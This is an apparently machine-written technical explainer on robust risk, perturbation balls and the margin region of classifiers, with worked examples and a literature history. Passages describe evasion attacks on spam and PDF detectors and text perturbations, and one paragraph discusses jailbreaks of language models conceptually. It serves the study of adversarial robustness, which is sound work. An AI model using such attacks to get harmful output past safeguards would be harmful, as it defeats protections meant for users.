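# Robust risk over perturbation balls and the margin of a classifier

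## Classifiers, risk and small changes to an input

In machine learning, the robust risk of a classifier is the probability that it gives a wrong label to at least one input in a small neighbourhood of a randomly drawn example. The neighbourhood usually contains all inputs within a fixed distance of the example. The more familiar error rate counts only mistakes on the example itself. A classifier's margin region is the set of inputs for which the prediction changes somewhere in their neighbourhood. Robust risk and the margin region both belong to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, and both draw on statistical learning theory and geometry.

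### Classifiers and standard risk

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a traveller who arrives on an island and wants to learn which papayas are tasty. The input space X is the set of all objects that might need a label, here all papayas, each described by its colour and softness. The label y is 1 if the papaya is tasty and 0 otherwise. A classifier h is a function that assigns a label to every point of X, including points that nobody will ever come across.

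With colour on one axis and softness on the other, a classifier divides the plane into regions, one for each label, though a region may be in several pieces. The decision boundary is the border between the regions. Many classifiers choose a label by computing a score. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented at a 2013 conference) labels an input x malicious if its score g(x) is zero or more and legitimate if the score is negative. The boundary is then where the score changes sign. For a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the boundary is a straight line in the plane and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. For a neural network, it can bend almost any way. Nothing in the definition of a classifier keeps the boundary away from the inputs that people care about.

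To judge a classifier one needs to know which inputs turn up. The data distribution D gives the probability of meeting each labelled example (x, y). The 0-1 loss of h on an example is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 if h(x) = y, and its average over D is the standard risk:

R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn at random from D.

The error region of h is the set of examples it mislabels, and the standard risk is the probability of this region. If the input determines the label, so that y = c(x) for some true labelling function c, the standard risk is the probability of the set of inputs where h and c disagree. The input may not determine the label, however. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no classifier has zero risk. The Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the more probable label at each input, has the lowest possible risk.

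In practice D is unknown, so people estimate the standard risk from a sample. The empirical risk of h on m examples is the fraction of them that h mislabels. If h is fixed before the sample is drawn and the examples are independent draws from D, the empirical risk equals the standard risk on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. A classifier with a true risk of 2%, tested on 10,000 examples, will usually have an empirical risk within a few tenths of a percentage point of 2%.

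The estimate is unreliable if the same sample was used to choose the classifier. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor of whether papayas are tasty that memorises the labels of its training examples and answers 0, for not tasty, everywhere else. If half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its empirical risk on the training sample is zero and its standard risk is one half.

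### Distances and balls

Calling a change "small" requires a measure of size. An input with n numerical features is a list of n numbers, and so is a change to it. A norm assigns a size to each such list so that only the zero change has size zero, multiplying a change by a number multiplies its size by that number's absolute value, and the size of two changes combined is at most the sum of their sizes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any feature.

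The ball of radius r around x contains every point whose difference from x has size at most r. In the plane, the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner, with its corners on the axes through x at distance r, because the absolute changes in the two coordinates can add up to at most r. The ℓ∞ ball is an upright square with sides of length 2r, because each coordinate can change by up to r independently of the other. In three dimensions, the shapes become a solid sphere, an octahedron and a cube. For equal r, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the boundaries of all three meet only at the corners of the ℓ1 ball.

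In high dimensions, the choice of norm strongly affects which changes a ball contains. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the first change but not the second, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains the second but not the first. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) note in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that the usual choice for images is an ℓ∞ ball of small radius, which lets each pixel change a little and is meant to capture changes that a viewer would not notice.

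When inputs are strings of bits, the natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The strings 0110 and 0011 differ in two places, so their distance is 2. The three-bit strings are the corners of a cube, and the Hamming ball of radius 1 around 000 contains that corner and its three neighbours, 100, 010 and 001. For strings of 100 bits, a ball of radius 1 has 101 members and a ball of radius 2 has 5,051, out of 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

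A ball is a special case of a perturbation set U(x), which contains x and every input an adversary may change it into. Attackers in practice often face constraints that no ball expresses. Biggio and colleagues studied detectors that classify PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, and with them keywords, but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file. The perturbation set is then the part of an ℓ1 ball in which no count is lower than in x.

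### The 2013 finding

Researchers working on spam filters had dealt with evasive senders for about a decade when, in 2013, two groups reported that small, well-chosen changes defeat much more capable classifiers. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial example" and add that Biggio's group observed the phenomenon independently. Szegedy's group took deep networks that recognised objects well in new images and searched for the change to a test image that would most increase the network's error. Changes too faint for a person to see could alter the network's answer at will. The search had picked each change for its effect, so random noise was not the cause.

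Biggio and colleagues ran smaller experiments that are easier to analyze. They moved an input step by step in the direction that lowered the score g fastest, and pulled it back whenever it left a ball of fixed radius around the original. On handwritten digits, they attacked a linear classifier trained on 100 images to tell 3 from 7. Changes totalling at most 5,000 grey levels were enough to make it label a 3 as a 7. Spread evenly over the image, that would be about 6 levels per pixel on a scale of 255, and the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. Among the PDF detectors, the linear one almost always let a malicious file through after 5 to 10 keywords were added. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, partly because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, which left the descent with no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards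 files resembling legitimate ones, the attacks on neural networks succeeded far more often.

Standard risk does not measure any of this, because it weights each input by its probability under D. An altered image that someone deliberately constructs may have probability zero under D, and then the label h gives it does not affect R(h). Biggio and colleagues point out that the usual evaluation assumes the data keep the same distribution, whereas in security applications an adversary deliberately changes it. In their plots, the detectors did well on the ordinary test, with zero modifications, and failed only as the permitted number of modifications grew.

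Suppose half of all inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have label 1, while the other half are spread evenly between 2 and 3 and have label 0. A threshold classifier h_a assigns label 1 to every x below a and label 0 to the rest. The standard risk is exactly zero for both a = 1.5 and a = 1.01, so no test sample drawn from D, however large, can distinguish the two classifiers. If an adversary can move each input by up to 0.1, no prediction changes with a = 1.5, but with a = 1.01 the adversary can push every input from 0.91 to 1 across the boundary, which is 4.5% of all the data. The classifiers differ in the distance between the data and the boundary, which standard risk does not measure.

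### Learning from a sample

So far the classifier has been given, but a learner has to produce one from examples. Most of the theory of robust risk still uses the model of learning that Valiant (1984) proposed in *A Theory of the Learnable*. In this model, a procedure receives randomly drawn examples of an unknown concept and must, with high probability, output a close approximation to it, whatever the distribution of the examples. Valiant used a single parameter to bound both the approximation error and the probability of failure, and required the procedure to run in polynomial time. The modern version uses a separate parameter for each and ignores running time when the question is how much data is needed.

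In that version the learner starts from a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed before any data arrive, such as all thresholds on a line or all neural networks of a given architecture. The class is learnable if there are an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses m(ε, δ) independent examples to output a classifier whose standard risk is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. This must hold for every data distribution under which some member of H has risk zero, a condition known as realisability. The model is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The agnostic version drops realisability and asks for a risk at most ε above the best in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest m that works.

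For a finite class H, the learner can use empirical risk minimisation, that is, output a member of H with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Under realisability some member makes none, so the learner's output makes none either. A classifier with risk above ε makes no mistakes on m independent examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Summing this bound over the class shows that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples suffice for risk at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. With a million classifiers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1,682 examples.

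Thresholds on a line form an infinite class, so the previous count does not apply to them, yet they are easier to learn. If the sample has a point in each of the two intervals of probability ε that border the true threshold, every threshold that fits the sample lies between those points and has risk at most ε. A sample of m examples misses a given interval with probability at most e^(−εm), so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is 369 for the same ε and δ.

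The relevant measure of H is therefore its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, rather than the number of classifiers it contains. A class shatters a set of points if its members label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Moving a to one side or the other of a single point gives that point either label, but for two points c₁ < c₂, no threshold gives 0 to c₁ and 1 to c₂. Intervals, which assign 1 inside and 0 outside, have dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Half-spaces in n dimensions have dimension n+1. The number of adjustable parameters is often a good guide to the VC dimension, but some families of sine curves with one parameter have infinite VC dimension.

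In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues built on the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to prove, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Finite VC dimension is necessary because a class of infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2m points for every m, and the labels of m of those points carry no information about the labels of the rest. For a class of VC dimension d, the sample complexity grows roughly as (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case and as (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

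Blumer and colleagues also let the learner output a classifier outside the class H it is trying to learn, since this can make the computation easier. A learner that must output a member of H is proper, and one that may output any classifier is improper. For standard risk, allowing improper learners reduces the required sample size only a little, because empirical risk minimisation is proper and already close to optimal. When an adversary may perturb the inputs, some classes can be learned only by an improper learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite an earlier result that gives a class of VC dimension 1, and a choice of perturbation sets, for which an improper learner succeeds but no proper learner does.

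## The robust loss and robust risk over a ball

Before asking how many examples a learner needs against an adversary, one has to fix the quantity that the learner should keep small. The robust loss replaces the 0-1 loss and depends on the labels that h gives to everything in the perturbation set U(x):

ℓ_U(h; x, y) = 1[there is z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A classifier therefore avoids the loss on an example only by giving the label y to all of U(x), and one exception costs as much as a thousand. The robust risk is the average of this loss over the data distribution:

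R_U(h) = E[ℓ_U(h; x, y)] = P(there is z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn at random from D.

When every U(x) is the perturbation ball of radius r around x, we write R_r(h) for the robust risk. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, define the loss in these words. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define it as the supremum of 1[h(z) ≠ y] over all z in U(x). The two definitions agree because the supremum of a set of zeros and ones is 1 exactly when the set contains a 1.

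For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let the true label be 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, and let h switch from 0 to 1 at 0.6. The standard risk of h is 0.10, because h is wrong only from 0.5 to 0.6. Now let an adversary move each input by up to r = 0.05. Inputs below 0.5 stay below 0.55, where h outputs 0, their correct label. Inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 are misclassified even when they are not moved. Inputs from 0.6 up to 0.65 have label 1, but the adversary can move them below 0.6, where h outputs 0. Inputs from 0.65 upwards cannot be moved below 0.6, so h still classifies them correctly. The robust loss is therefore 1 only from 0.5 to 0.65, and the robust risk is 0.15. Of this, 0.10 comes from inputs that h already misclassifies and 0.05 from inputs that it misclassifies only when the adversary moves them.

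### What the formula assumes

The robust risk takes the maximum inside the expectation, so the adversary sees each example before choosing z and can change each one differently. If the maximum were outside the expectation, the adversary would have to choose one change for all examples. Suppose half of all examples lie at x = 0 with label 0 and half at x = 1 with label 1, h switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and the adversary can shift inputs by up to 0.6. The adversary can move 0 to 0.6 and 1 to 0.4, which makes h misclassify every example. If it had to shift all inputs by the same amount, it could make h misclassify at most half of them.

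Which order is appropriate depends on what causes the change. A camera with dead pixels loses the same pixels in every picture, whereas someone who edits pictures on purpose can edit each one differently. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered both orders when building classifiers that withstand the loss of features. They describe a deletion common to all examples as the less pessimistic assumption, but it is harder to compute with. When every example has its own worst deletion, the problem splits into many small ones that are easy to solve. A common deletion prevents this split, and the only exact method they offer is to try every possible set of features, which works only when there are few sets to try.

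The formula also takes the worst z, not a typical one, and the difference can be large. Suppose that random noise replaces the adversary in the example on the line, shifting each x by an amount u, uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. For a given u, h errs on the inputs from 0.5 up to 0.6 − u. This interval has length 0.10 − u, which averages 0.10 over all u, so noise with the same range as the attack leaves the error rate unchanged. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found much the same in neural networks that read handwritten digits. A network trained on ordinary images mislabelled 89.4% of the images their attack produced, and two others, trained on images with random noise, mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4%. They attribute this to random pixel changes mostly cancelling out in a weighted sum, while an attacker chooses the changes so that they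 add up.

The condition "there is z" requires only that a bad input exist, not that anybody could find it, so the adversary in effect knows h completely and has unlimited time to compute. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, made a similar assumption of complete information for spam, and Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that it is rarely true in practice. Lowd and Meek's adversary can only submit messages to a filter and see which ones it blocks. For linear filters with continuous features, this is nearly as good as full knowledge, because a moderate number of queries is enough to find a message that passes at a cost as close to the minimum as the adversary likes. For other filters, secrecy does help. Lowd and Meek describe one that lets through exactly two possible messages, so an adversary who knows one can find the other only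 by luck or exhaustive search. The robust loss on x is still 1 if that second message lies in U(x).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stress in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a small worst-case loss over a set of perturbations rules out every attack within that set, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a defence against a particular attack offers no assurance about the next one. A small worst-case loss guarantees nothing about attacks outside the set.

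Robust risk is hard to measure. For a fixed classifier, the average robust loss on m random examples estimates the robust risk just as well as the average 0-1 loss estimates the standard risk, provided one can evaluate the loss on each example. Checking whether h mislabels x takes one query, but checking the robust loss may take many more, and Ashtiani and colleagues give simple classes of classifiers for which no finite number of queries is enough. In practice, people run an attack. If it finds a z in the ball that h mislabels, the loss is 1. If it fails, such a z may still exist, so the error rate under attack is only a lower bound on the average robust loss. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of the test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, so its robust risk on those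 images was at least 54%.

The formula compares h(z) with y, the label of x, even if the true label of z is different. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, give the example of a rule that decides which employees get a bonus. A manager who rounds the reported hours does not change who has earned one, so the rule should give the answer that fits the original record. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this the corrupted-instance view and contrast it with definitions that judge h(z) by another standard. Comparing with y is natural for the bonus rule, but less so if the true label changes within U(x). In that case, as Ashtiani and colleagues remark, even the true labelling function has positive robust loss.

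### Basic properties

If U(x) contains only x, the robust loss is the 0-1 loss and the robust risk is the standard risk. For balls this happens at r = 0.

Enlarging the perturbation sets never lowers the robust risk. Suppose every U(x) is contained in a larger set V(x). Any z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y is also in V(x), so whenever the robust loss over U is 1, the robust loss over V is also 1. Averaging over D gives R_U(h) ≤ R_V(h). In particular, R_r(h) never falls as r grows, and for equal r the robust risk over ℓ1 balls is at most that over ℓ2 balls, which is at most that over ℓ∞ balls. Robust risk is also never below standard risk when U(x) contains x, as a ball around x does.

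This last step uses the assumption that x belongs to U(x), meaning that the adversary may leave the input unchanged. Ashtiani and colleagues make this assumption, whereas Montasser and colleagues require only that U(x) be nonempty. Without the assumption, the inequality can fail. In the example on the line, suppose the adversary must move every input up by exactly 0.1, stopping at 1. Then h outputs 1 on the moved input exactly when the original x is at least 0.5, which is the correct label. The robust risk is therefore zero, while the standard risk is still 0.10.

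In the example, the robust risk is 0.10 + r for r up to 0.1, because perturbations cause new errors only on inputs above 0.6. Beyond that, perturbations can also move some inputs below 0.5 to 0.6, and the robust risk is 2r until r = 0.4. It then grows more slowly, because every input above 0.6 already counts as an error, and reaches 1 at r = 0.6, where every ball contains inputs with both predictions. A classifier that always predicts 0 is wrong on half of all inputs, but no perturbation can change its prediction, so its robust risk is 0.5 at every radius. By robust risk, h is better than this classifier for r below 0.25 and worse for r above 0.25, so a claim that one classifier is more robust than another must specify the radius.

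The definition also assumes that the set of examples with robust loss 1 has a probability. This can fail for a strange enough U, and Ashtiani and colleagues give a case in which the robust loss of an ordinary threshold classifier has no well-defined average. They prove that the assumption holds if each U(x) is an open set and z lies in U(x) exactly when x lies in U(z). By the second condition, the inputs whose perturbation set meets the region where h outputs 1 are the union of the sets U(a) over all points a in that region. A union of open sets is open, so it has a probability. Balls without their outer surface meet both conditions.

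### How the form arose

Dalvi and colleagues wrote the oldest of the papers to which Hanneke and Shaeiri trace the subject. Spammers had learned to evade filters by adding innocent words or breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer gains a fixed amount when the filter classifies spam as legitimate. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost disguise and uses it if its cost is less than the gain. Much like the robust loss, the filter's expected utility depends on how it classifies the altered message and on the class of the original.

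If the filter does not account for the spammer, an attack succeeds exactly when the filter passes some message whose cost is below the gain. The loss on spam is therefore the robust loss with U(x) equal to the set of all such messages, whether or not the filter passes them. For legitimate mail, U(x) contains only x, since the spammer cannot alter other people's messages. Dalvi and colleagues did not define a robust risk, however. Their spammer maximises his own profit, which is not simply the filter's loss, and their model can weight the filter's two kinds of mistake differently and include a cost for measuring features.

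Lowd and Meek study only the geometric part of the problem. They start from the message the spammer would most like to send and define the cost of any other message as its weighted ℓ1 distance from that one. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among the messages that the filter lets through. The ball of radius r around the spammer's preferred message contains a message that the filter lets through exactly when the minimal adversarial cost is at most r. Lowd and Meek assume no probability distribution over messages, so they have no average loss, or risk.

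Globerson and Roweis sought a linear classifier with a small sum of worst-case losses over the training examples, where an adversary could delete up to K features from each input by setting them to zero. They used the hinge loss, a surrogate that is never below the 0-1 loss. In a linear score, each feature contributes its value times its weight, so the worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. On images of digits, deleting the 50 worst pixels made a five resemble a three. In an artificial test, one feature carried much more information than the others, and the researchers deleted it from a growing share of the test inputs. The errors of a standard linear method rose, while those of the robust classifier stayed roughly constant.

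Feige and colleagues introduced the expected worst case to learning theory. They assign to each input x a finite set of at most m corrupted versions, which the learner knows, and define the loss of h as the expectation over x of the largest loss of h on any of them, measured against the true label of x. For a classifier that always answers 0 or 1, this is the robust risk under a fixed labelling function. The definition uses no metric, and the corrupted inputs may even belong to a different space from the originals. Mansour and others had earlier studied an adversary who picks one of m modification rules before the input appears. Feige and colleagues calculate that, in that framework, letting the adversary move after seeing the input increases the number of rules from m to m^n, where n is the number of possible inputs. With three options and ten inputs, that makes 59,049 rules instead of three.

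In neural network research, Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each pixel by a fixed amount, which gives an ℓ∞ ball, and derived a one-step attack from the gradient of the network's training loss. They noted that training on the resulting images can be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary. Mądry and colleagues started from this view. They minimise the expectation over (x, y) of the largest value of L(θ, x+δ, y) over all δ in S, where θ is the network's parameters, L is its loss and S is the set of allowed changes. They credit the general form to robust optimisation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. If L is the 0-1 loss and S is a ball around zero, the expression equals R_r(h). In training, L has to be a smoother surrogate loss.

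In 2019, Montasser and colleagues generalized from balls to arbitrary sets by letting U be any map that assigns a non-empty set of inputs to each x. They wanted theorems that hold whatever the adversary can do, for which the shape of a ball is irrelevant. The definition covers Hamming balls, deletions and finite lists of corruptions, so a bound that holds for every U applies to all of them. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the same definition in their 2026 work.

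### Choosing the perturbation set

The theory does not specify U, and unless h is constant, its robust risk can be anything from its standard risk up to 1, depending on how large the sets in U are.

For images, U is meant to keep the adversary from changing what the image shows. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers use a norm ball as a proxy for looking the same. They consider robustness within such a ball necessary but not sufficient for security. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with ℓ∞ balls, also named better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research.

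Goodfellow and colleagues had a more specific reason for the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences below 1/255 of the full range. A classifier has no reason to change its answer when every pixel changes by less than the camera can record. This limit applies to each pixel separately, which justifies the ℓ∞ norm, and its size gives the radius. Their best-known example used a radius of 0.007 for photographs, which corresponds to the smallest bit. The argument does not justify the larger radii in common use. For handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, on the grounds that such pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits. The radius of 8/255 that Rando and colleagues cite as typical is eight steps of an 8-bit scale, so it also depends on a judgement about what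 people notice.

A small limit on the change to each pixel can still allow a large change in the score when there are many pixels. Suppose a linear score on n pixels has weights with average absolute value w. An adversary who moves each pixel by r in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by r·w·n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is r for any n. With r = 0.1 and 784 pixels, the score rises by 78.4w, compared with 0.1w from changing a single typical pixel by 0.1.

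The radius r can also be too large to be useful. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of every image. At r = 0.5, a classifier's robust loss is therefore 1 on every example whose label differs from the one it gives the grey image, so with ten equally common digits, no classifier can have a robust risk below 0.9. At r = 0.25, this problem does not arise for pixels that are pure ink or pure paper, because a pixel starting at 0 stays at or below 0.25 and one starting at 1 stays at or above 0.75.

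Many changes that preserve the label do not fit in a small ball. Rotating a photograph by three degrees does not affect what it shows, but in an image 224 pixels wide it moves the outer parts by almost six pixels. Where a dark edge shifts onto a light background, the pixel value can change by nearly the whole range. For robustness to rotation, one defines U(x) as the set of all versions of x rotated by at most three degrees. This set contains large changes of one kind and no noise, so a classifier can be robust over it without being robust over an ℓ∞ ball, and vice versa. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions small stickers on traffic signs that can mislead the vision systems of self-driving cars. A suitable U(x) for such stickers contains all images that differ from x only inside a small patch, by any amount.

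#### Text

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that ℓp norms do not apply directly to words because words have no natural size. The usual substitute is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. It is a metric, so it defines balls. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses a more general version that counts edits to tokens, the units into which a language model divides text, and lets the user specify which kinds of edit the adversary can make. If only deletions are allowed, "cart" can become "cat" but not the reverse. The distance is then not symmetric, and z may lie in U(x) while x does not lie in U(z).

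Such one-way sets matter to a defender who receives z and wants to know the original input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the set of possible originals the inverse ball. If the adversary can make all three kinds of edit, the inverse ball is the same as the ball around z. If the adversary can only insert tokens, up to r of them, the inverse ball contains everything reachable from z by deleting up to r tokens.

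Even a ball of radius 1 is large here. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 999,980 ways to replace one token and 1,049,980 different results of inserting one, so the ball contains about two million texts. Many of them are gibberish, and edit distance is a poor proxy for meaning, since adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) lists several heuristic rules that earlier researchers used to limit this problem, such as flipping a character, changing number or gender, or replacing a word with a synonym. Others put an ordinary norm ball around the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) describes an attack of this kind, which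 needs a second language model to turn the perturbed embeddings back into text because most points in the ball correspond to no word.

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists stable output when the prompt is rephrased without changing its meaning as one kind of robustness. This amounts to taking U(x) to be the set of all texts that mean the same as x. This set is probably closest to what people want, but nobody can list its members, and deciding whether a text belongs to it requires a judge who may be wrong.

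Work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful output in spite of its safeguards, mostly sets no bound on the perturbation. Rando and colleagues explain that it makes sense to stay near a cat picture because its correct label depends on the picture. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. In the notation of robust risk, U(x) becomes the set of all texts for every x. The robust loss is then the same for every x, 1 if any prompt elicits a harmful answer and 0 if none does, so the robust risk is also either 0 or 1. Two models with very different defences both have robust risk 1 if at least one prompt succeeds against each. Even that prompt may be of no interest, since a request to repeat a given harmful text could count. Rando and colleagues conclude that research on jailbreaks lacks a narrow task, comparable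 to robustness in an ℓp ball, on which to compare attacks and defences.

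## The margin region and its part in robust risk

In the example on the line, part of the robust risk came from inputs that h already mislabels and part from inputs that an adversary can push across the point where the prediction changes. Ashtiani and colleagues describe the mistakes by the error region, written err_h, and the changes of prediction by the margin region, which contains the inputs that have a differently labelled point in their perturbation set:

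mar_h = {x : there is z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ h(x)}.

The margin region depends only on h and U, not on the true label of x or the data distribution. (Formally, Ashtiani and colleagues use a set of pairs (x, y), but whenever it contains (x, 0) it also contains (x, 1).) A constant classifier has an empty margin region, however often it is wrong. Flipping every prediction of a binary classifier leaves its margin region unchanged, even though it reverses which predictions are correct.

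When U(x) is a ball of radius r around x, the margin region is a strip along the decision boundary. It consists of the points labelled 0 that lie within distance r of a point labelled 1, and the points labelled 1 that lie within distance r of a point labelled 0. In the example, h switches from 0 to 1 at 0.6 and r is 0.05, so the margin region is [0.55, 0.65).

The margin region can lie on only one side of the boundary if the adversary cannot reverse its changes. Suppose the adversary can raise an input by up to 0.05 but never lower it. Inputs at 0.6 or above can no longer cross the boundary, so the margin region shrinks to [0.55, 0.6). Since h already mislabels every input in this interval, the robust risk equals the standard risk of 0.10.

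### Robust risk as the probability of a union

The robust loss on (x, y) is 1 exactly when the example is in the error region, the margin region or both. To prove this, first suppose the loss is 1. Then h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x). If h(x) ≠ y, the example is in the error region. If h(x) = y, then h(z) ≠ h(x), so x is in the margin region.

For the converse, suppose first that the example is in the error region. Then x itself is a point of U(x) with the wrong label, and the loss is 1. Now suppose that x is in the margin region. Then some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x), and since two different labels cannot both equal y, h mislabels at least one of x and z. Both lie in U(x), so the loss is again 1. Averaging over the data distribution gives

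R_U(h) = P(err_h ∪ mar_h) = P(err_h) + P(mar_h) − P(err_h ∩ mar_h).

The robust risk is therefore at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum. The proof works for any number of labels.

The converse requires x to belong to U(x). The identity fails for the adversary who must raise every input by exactly 0.1. The interval from 0.5 up to 0.6 is both the error region and the margin region, so the union has probability 0.10, but the robust risk is zero. The first half of the proof does not need this condition, so the probability of the union is still an upper bound on the robust risk.

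Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, reached a similar result earlier by changing the classifier instead of splitting the loss. From h they build a corrupted classifier with an extra output, ⊥, which counts as wrong whatever the true label is. The corrupted classifier gives x a label if h gives that label to every point in the perturbation set of x, and outputs ⊥ if h gives both labels within the set. Its standard risk equals the robust risk of h, so they can apply ordinary learning theory to it.

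In the example, the corrupted classifier outputs 0 below 0.55, ⊥ from 0.55 up to 0.65, and 1 from 0.65 on. It is wrong on the whole margin region, which has probability 0.10, and from 0.5 up to 0.55, where h gives the wrong label to the entire ball. The second interval has probability 0.05, so the risk is again 0.15. The construction also works when x is not in U(x). For example, if the adversary must add 0.1, each perturbation set has a single member, so ⊥ never occurs. The corrupted classifier then switches at 0.5, like the true label, and has zero risk.

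### Boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the robust risk into two parts that do not overlap. Their classifiers predict the sign of a score f, with labels −1 and +1. They define the neighbourhood of the decision boundary as the set of inputs x whose ball contains some x′ with f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Apart from scores of exactly zero, which they count as an error for either label, this is the margin region for a perturbation ball. The boundary error is the probability that an example lies in this neighbourhood and has the correct label:

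R_bdy(h) = P(x is in mar_h and h(x) = y).

With "natural error" as their name for standard risk, the decomposition is

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Robust risk splits into standard risk and boundary error. This follows from the union identity, since the union consists of the error region and the part of the margin region outside it. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, use the same split and describe boundary error as the probability of correctly classified points near the boundary that a powerful adversary might get misclassified. "Might" is too weak if the adversary can reach the whole ball, because the ball around each such point contains an input that h gets wrong.

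Boundary error is at most the probability of the margin region, and it is smaller whenever some mislabelled inputs also lie in that region. In the example, the error region is [0.5, 0.6) and the margin region is [0.55, 0.65), each with probability 0.10. They overlap on [0.55, 0.6), which has probability 0.05. The boundary error is the probability of the rest of the margin region, [0.6, 0.65), which is also 0.05. The robust risk is the probability of the error region plus the boundary error, 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Adding the probabilities of the two regions would give 0.20, which counts the overlap twice.

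With two labels, a mislabelled input lies in the margin region exactly when some perturbation would correct it. This holds for half of the errors in the example, but for inputs from 0.5 up to 0.55, h is wrong on the whole ball. With more than two labels, perturbing a mislabelled input in the margin region may change the prediction only to another wrong label.

As r grows, the margin region of h widens to [0.6 − r, 0.6 + r), while the error region stays the same. For r ≥ 0.1, the margin region contains every error, so the robust risk equals the probability of the margin region. At r = 0.2, the robust risk is 0.40, of which 0.10 is natural error and 0.30 is boundary error.

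A lower boundary error does not by itself mean a more robust classifier. With r still at 0.05, a classifier that switches at 0.5 always agrees with the true label, so its natural error is 0 and its boundary error is 0.10. If the switch moves to 0.55, the inputs from 0.5 up to 0.55 become errors, and the boundary error falls to 0.05 because it no longer counts them. The robust risk is 0.10 in both cases. A classifier that is wrong on every input has a boundary error of zero.

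Zhang and colleagues use the split of robust error into natural error and boundary error to study the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In one of their examples, the classifier with zero natural error has a boundary error of 1. Their training method, TRADES, is based on a weighted sum of the two errors.

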